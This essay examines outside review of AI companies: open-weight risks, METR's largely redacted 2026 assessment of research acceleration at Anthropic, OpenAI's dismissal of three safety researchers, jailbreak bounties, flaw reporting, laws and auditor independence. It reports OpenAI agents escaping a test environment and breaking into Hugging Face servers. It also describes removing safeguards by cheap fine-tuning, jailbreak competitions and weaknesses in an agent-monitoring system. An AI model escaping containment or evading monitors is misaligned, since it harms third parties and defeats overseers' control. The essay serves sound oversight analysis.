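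Reviewers who have a model's published weights may still lack information about its training data or the hardware to run it. Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that Grok-1 came with very little information about its training data. The download was about 318 gigabytes, and the model probably needed some 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Independent study of a model this large is therefore mainly limited to people with well-equipped laboratories or money to rent computers.

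The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them. If reviewers discover that a model on a company's servers gives useful help with a serious crime, the company can withdraw it the same day. If the weights are public, the company can release a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. Unlike COVIDSafe's users, who had good reason to install security updates, someone who wants a model for a crime has good reason to keep the unsafe version.

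Safeguards trained into an open model are also easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training that made the largest Llama 2 chat model comply with most harmful requests. Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models. Criminals can use this method, but so can outside researchers who want to find and report weaknesses in models whose weights they cannot see.

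Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. Releasing a weak model adds little to what criminals could already get elsewhere, and the research benefits may easily justify it. For a model that might help someone carry out a major attack, starting with white-box access for selected reviewers would be safer, because a developer can publish weights later but cannot take them back. This could preserve much of the benefit, since a few specialists found most of the serious voting and tracing flaws. But the Swiss authorities did not pick the people who found the trapdoor, so a restricted programme would work better if the developer did not control who could join or what reviewers could publish.

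## External reviews of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Some AI companies now show outside reviewers internal data that the public cannot obtain. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave especially deep access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It chose its methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

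### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on METR's review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented" and adds that it included forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

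Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR's central estimate is that the company's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

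METR also had to judge the cause of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably treated this as very weak evidence, since someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

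Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts.

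Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers of its conclusion knew that much of the support for it was missing. Heavy redaction can be avoided. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company withheld information important to the conclusions except where METR said so. The November study dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably what competitors would most like to know.

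### What a reader can check

Outsiders can test the models Anthropic has released and see how quickly their scores have risen. But Mowshowitz points out that, from those models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and that its rate did not change lastingly. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. Readers can repeat calculations with the scores METR published, but they cannot run the unreleased models to check those scores.

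It is even harder to check how much of the acceleration came from AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so even she had to rely on the judgement of the colleagues who wrote it.

Readers can still look for signs that METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion,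 and outsiders might never have known about it if METR had not reported it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some corroboration, because he could see the evidence. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating. Readers of METR's report cannot check its conclusions the way anyone could check the Swiss trapdoor in 2019, by running the fake proofs that exposed it.

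### What the August report left out

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public about this subject in August. Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower but could plausibly exceed two.

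METR calculated from the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.2.

The number also mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early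 warning threshold.

Cotra argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of two. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic had already told investors, before Cotra made her argument, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

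This is probably the clearest benefit of METR's access. The discrepancy was between the public report and a document that Anthropic had not published, so nobody could have found it from the public report alone.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also brought in METR in 2026 to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR published its findings in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

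OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports a different account from the researchers. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three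 also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can reasonably forbid staff to share some information even with a reviewer it has invited, and an employee can break such a rule with good intentions. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was dangerous, commercially valuable or just embarrassing.

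Swiss Post and the Australian government also restricted the use of information about their systems, but their terms applied to outsiders who wanted to read code. Those outsiders could refuse the terms and work from an unofficial copy or a decompiled app, whereas an OpenAI employee risks losing their job. Reviewers of AI companies also rely on employees more than code reviewers do. Someone with a voting system's code and specification can work alone, but METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal figures meant. If staff are afraid to talk to a reviewer, the review will suffer even if the reviewer is free to publish everything.

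Besides the Hugging Face investigation, METR tested OpenAI's system for monitoring the company's internal AI agents. METR found several new weaknesses in the system and published the results in October 2026.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports

People can look for ways around a model's safeguards without an invitation from the company, and some companies pay them for it. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results. In early tests of a new set of filters, it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to find one, and none succeeded.

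The filters in that test also blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for about a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. This shows that a failed attack on one version can reveal little about the next, though it doesn't prove that the first group missed something, because the two versions were different.

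OpenAI ran similar bounties in 2025 to test ChatGPT's safeguards against biological misuse, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT to answer all ten test questions. It selected participants from applicants and required them to keep their prompts and findings confidential. It does not appear to have published how many took part or what they found, so the public can learn very little from these bounties.

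A larger competition that year, run by the company Gray Swan with support from the UK AI Security Institute, attracted nearly 2,000 people. They made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in thirty. In the Swiss intrusion test of 2019, thousands of people registered and nobody changed a vote. The two events had very different goals, but crowds seem better suited to finding failures in AI models than flaws in cryptography, because anyone who can write a persuasive message can attack a model. The competition is not evidence that crowds would be good at finding problems that can only be found with internal data, such as the gap between Anthropic's two August reports.

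Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break the company's terms of use and lose their accounts. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Later that year the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

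*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed three changes to how people report flaws in AI models. Reports would follow a standard form, so that developers could reproduce and rank the problems. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for the people who send them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect.

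The last proposal matters because a flaw in one model often exists in others. A researcher who finds a sentence that defeats the safeguards of five companies' models may currently have to find five contact addresses and accept five sets of terms. If she reports it to only one company, the other four stay vulnerable, and that company's repair may lead attackers to try the same sentence on the other models. Governments had the same problem with the tracing code that Australia took from Singapore and the trapdoor that iVote shared with Swiss Post's system.

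### What the law requires

Most outside reviews of AI companies are still voluntary. The main laws that apply to the largest developers differ in whether they require any:

| Law | Start | Outside review | Other relevant duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
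| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | Publish the audit report, with redactions |
| European Union, AI Act | Enforcement of rules for general-purpose models from August 2026 | Expected under a voluntary code of practice, with exceptions | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |

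The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but does not require outside evaluators. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluation. A developer can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

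Signatories of the code also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to a model after its release and not to retaliate when they publish, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Except in unusual cases, a company may not delay publication by more than 30 working days. These terms are much closer to those Swiss Post offers now than to those it offered in 2019.

California's law allows companies to redact trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. Someone with the authority to demand the full version could therefore check later whether the redactions were fair.

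### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared proposals for AI audits with established audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They argued that requiring audits would achieve little unless policymakers also decided who selects the auditors, who pays them and what they may see. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and so does an auditor who depends on the company for access, even if the company doesn't pay them.

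A field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence for this concern. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories as above the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

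The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much was due to payment alone. A measurement of chimney smoke is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about AI research, so a lenient AI auditor is less likely to be caught. That probably makes the choice of auditor more important for AI.

METR avoids taking payment from the companies it reviews but still depends on them for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access. The Illinois Act gives auditors a legal right to the materials they reasonably need, which should make them less dependent on the company's goodwill. But it apparently leaves developers to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

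The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed standards for such audits in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with colleagues at AVERI and elsewhere, sets out four levels of assurance. The first is a time-limited audit with restricted access, roughly like the outside testing companies already arrange. The paper recommends this level as a minimum for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The fourth would involve continuous checks that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditors.

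These levels would let readers see how much an audit could have found. Without them, a company could describe both a two-week test and a year-long investigation as an "independent audit". No current review appears to come near the fourth level. METR said the practices in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the process.

### The Swiss conditions applied to AI companies

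Several conditions helped outside reviewers in Switzerland and, less consistently, in contact tracing. AI companies now meet some of them, though often by choice.

A Swiss rule required Swiss Post to publish its code for anyone to examine. Anthropic volunteered for METR's assessment, so it could drop one of the planned checks. The Illinois Act will remove some of that discretion from 2028, but it gives the right of access to an appointed auditor and makes no provision for uninvited reviewers like those who found the 2019 trapdoor.

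AI reviewers also have less freedom to publish than reviewers of voting code. Anyone who finds a flaw in the current Swiss voting system can publish the details, though Swiss Post asks for time to respond to serious ones. METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but not most of its best evidence. Illinois auditors may have to work under confidentiality agreements, and the developer redacts their reports. The European code gives independent researchers more freedom, but mainly to study models from the outside.

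Money for specialists seems to be the easiest condition to meet. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, several hundred times what Swiss Post had paid in bounties by July. Skilled people may be scarcer than money because companies and reviewers recruit from the same small group, as with the job offer to a member of METR's team.

Reviews of Anthropic have also become fairly regular. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the company's argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage. METR had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did "not adequately support" its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions. METR's *Updated Review of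 "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report depended substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave this out. By November, METR had seen far more internal data and could question what the company had withheld from its August report.

This repetition helped METR ask better questions, but METR carried out all of these reviews and may miss the same kinds of problem each time. Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In October 2026 it said that six METR employees had workspace, company equipment and internal tools at its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face responded that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Giving a second organisation the same data would do more to make the results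 repeatable than enlarging METR's team would.

Companies have little obligation to respond to reviewers' findings. Laws in California and New York require them to report certain incidents, but a reviewer's criticism of a risk report does not count as one. McCandlish replied to METR on social media and Anthropic later announced that it had met its threshold, but neither METR nor the public could have compelled a reply. Australia's slow response to flaws in COVIDSafe showed how much can depend on an operator's willingness to respond.

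The largest difference is in the power to halt deployment. A Swiss canton needs federal approval to use an internet voting system, so an unresolved flaw can keep the system out of an election. None of the three American state laws requires a model to pass an outside audit before release. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out the ban. The European Commission's power is closest to that of the Swiss authorities, because it can evaluate a model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

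Even a strong power over public releases would not stop a company from using a model internally first. A voting system can't affect an election until officials use it, but an unreleased AI model can help build its successor. METR's assessment was largely about this kind of internal use.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A report that included a working jailbreak or a model's answers to questions about biological weapons could help criminals. Coordinated disclosure partly solves this problem by letting researchers announce that a flaw exists and how serious it is while withholding the method. It works less well for AI models than for ordinary software, because a developer may never be able to fix a model completely and so may never consider the details safe to publish.

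Reviewers can also be a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached sensitive information, but a similar attack on a reviewer holding unpublished research or model weights could be far more damaging. The restrictions the Illinois Act allows would reduce this risk, but a ban on taking notes would make it harder for auditors to explain and defend their conclusions.

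Trade secrets are harder to assess because the company benefits directly from protecting them. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. People who worry about rapid AI progress might welcome that secrecy. METR recorded the argument without endorsing it, and said the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been released otherwise. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information.

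A subpoena would be one form of staged access, in which different people see the evidence at different times. A regulator might receive the full report immediately, and the public might receive most of it a year later, when competitors would gain less from it. The delay is a problem because, as Brinsa points out, oversight has to happen between an advance inside the company and its public disclosure. If research is moving twice as fast, the company will have made about two years of progress at the old rate by the time the public sees the evidence.

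Giving a second team secure access could help sooner. Anthropic could share the same data under the same confidentiality rules and ask the team for its own estimate before showing it METR's. If the two estimates were 1.9 and 2.1, readers would have better reason to believe METR without learning any of Anthropic's secrets. If the second team's estimate were 1.2, readers would know that the confidential evidence could be interpreted very differently.
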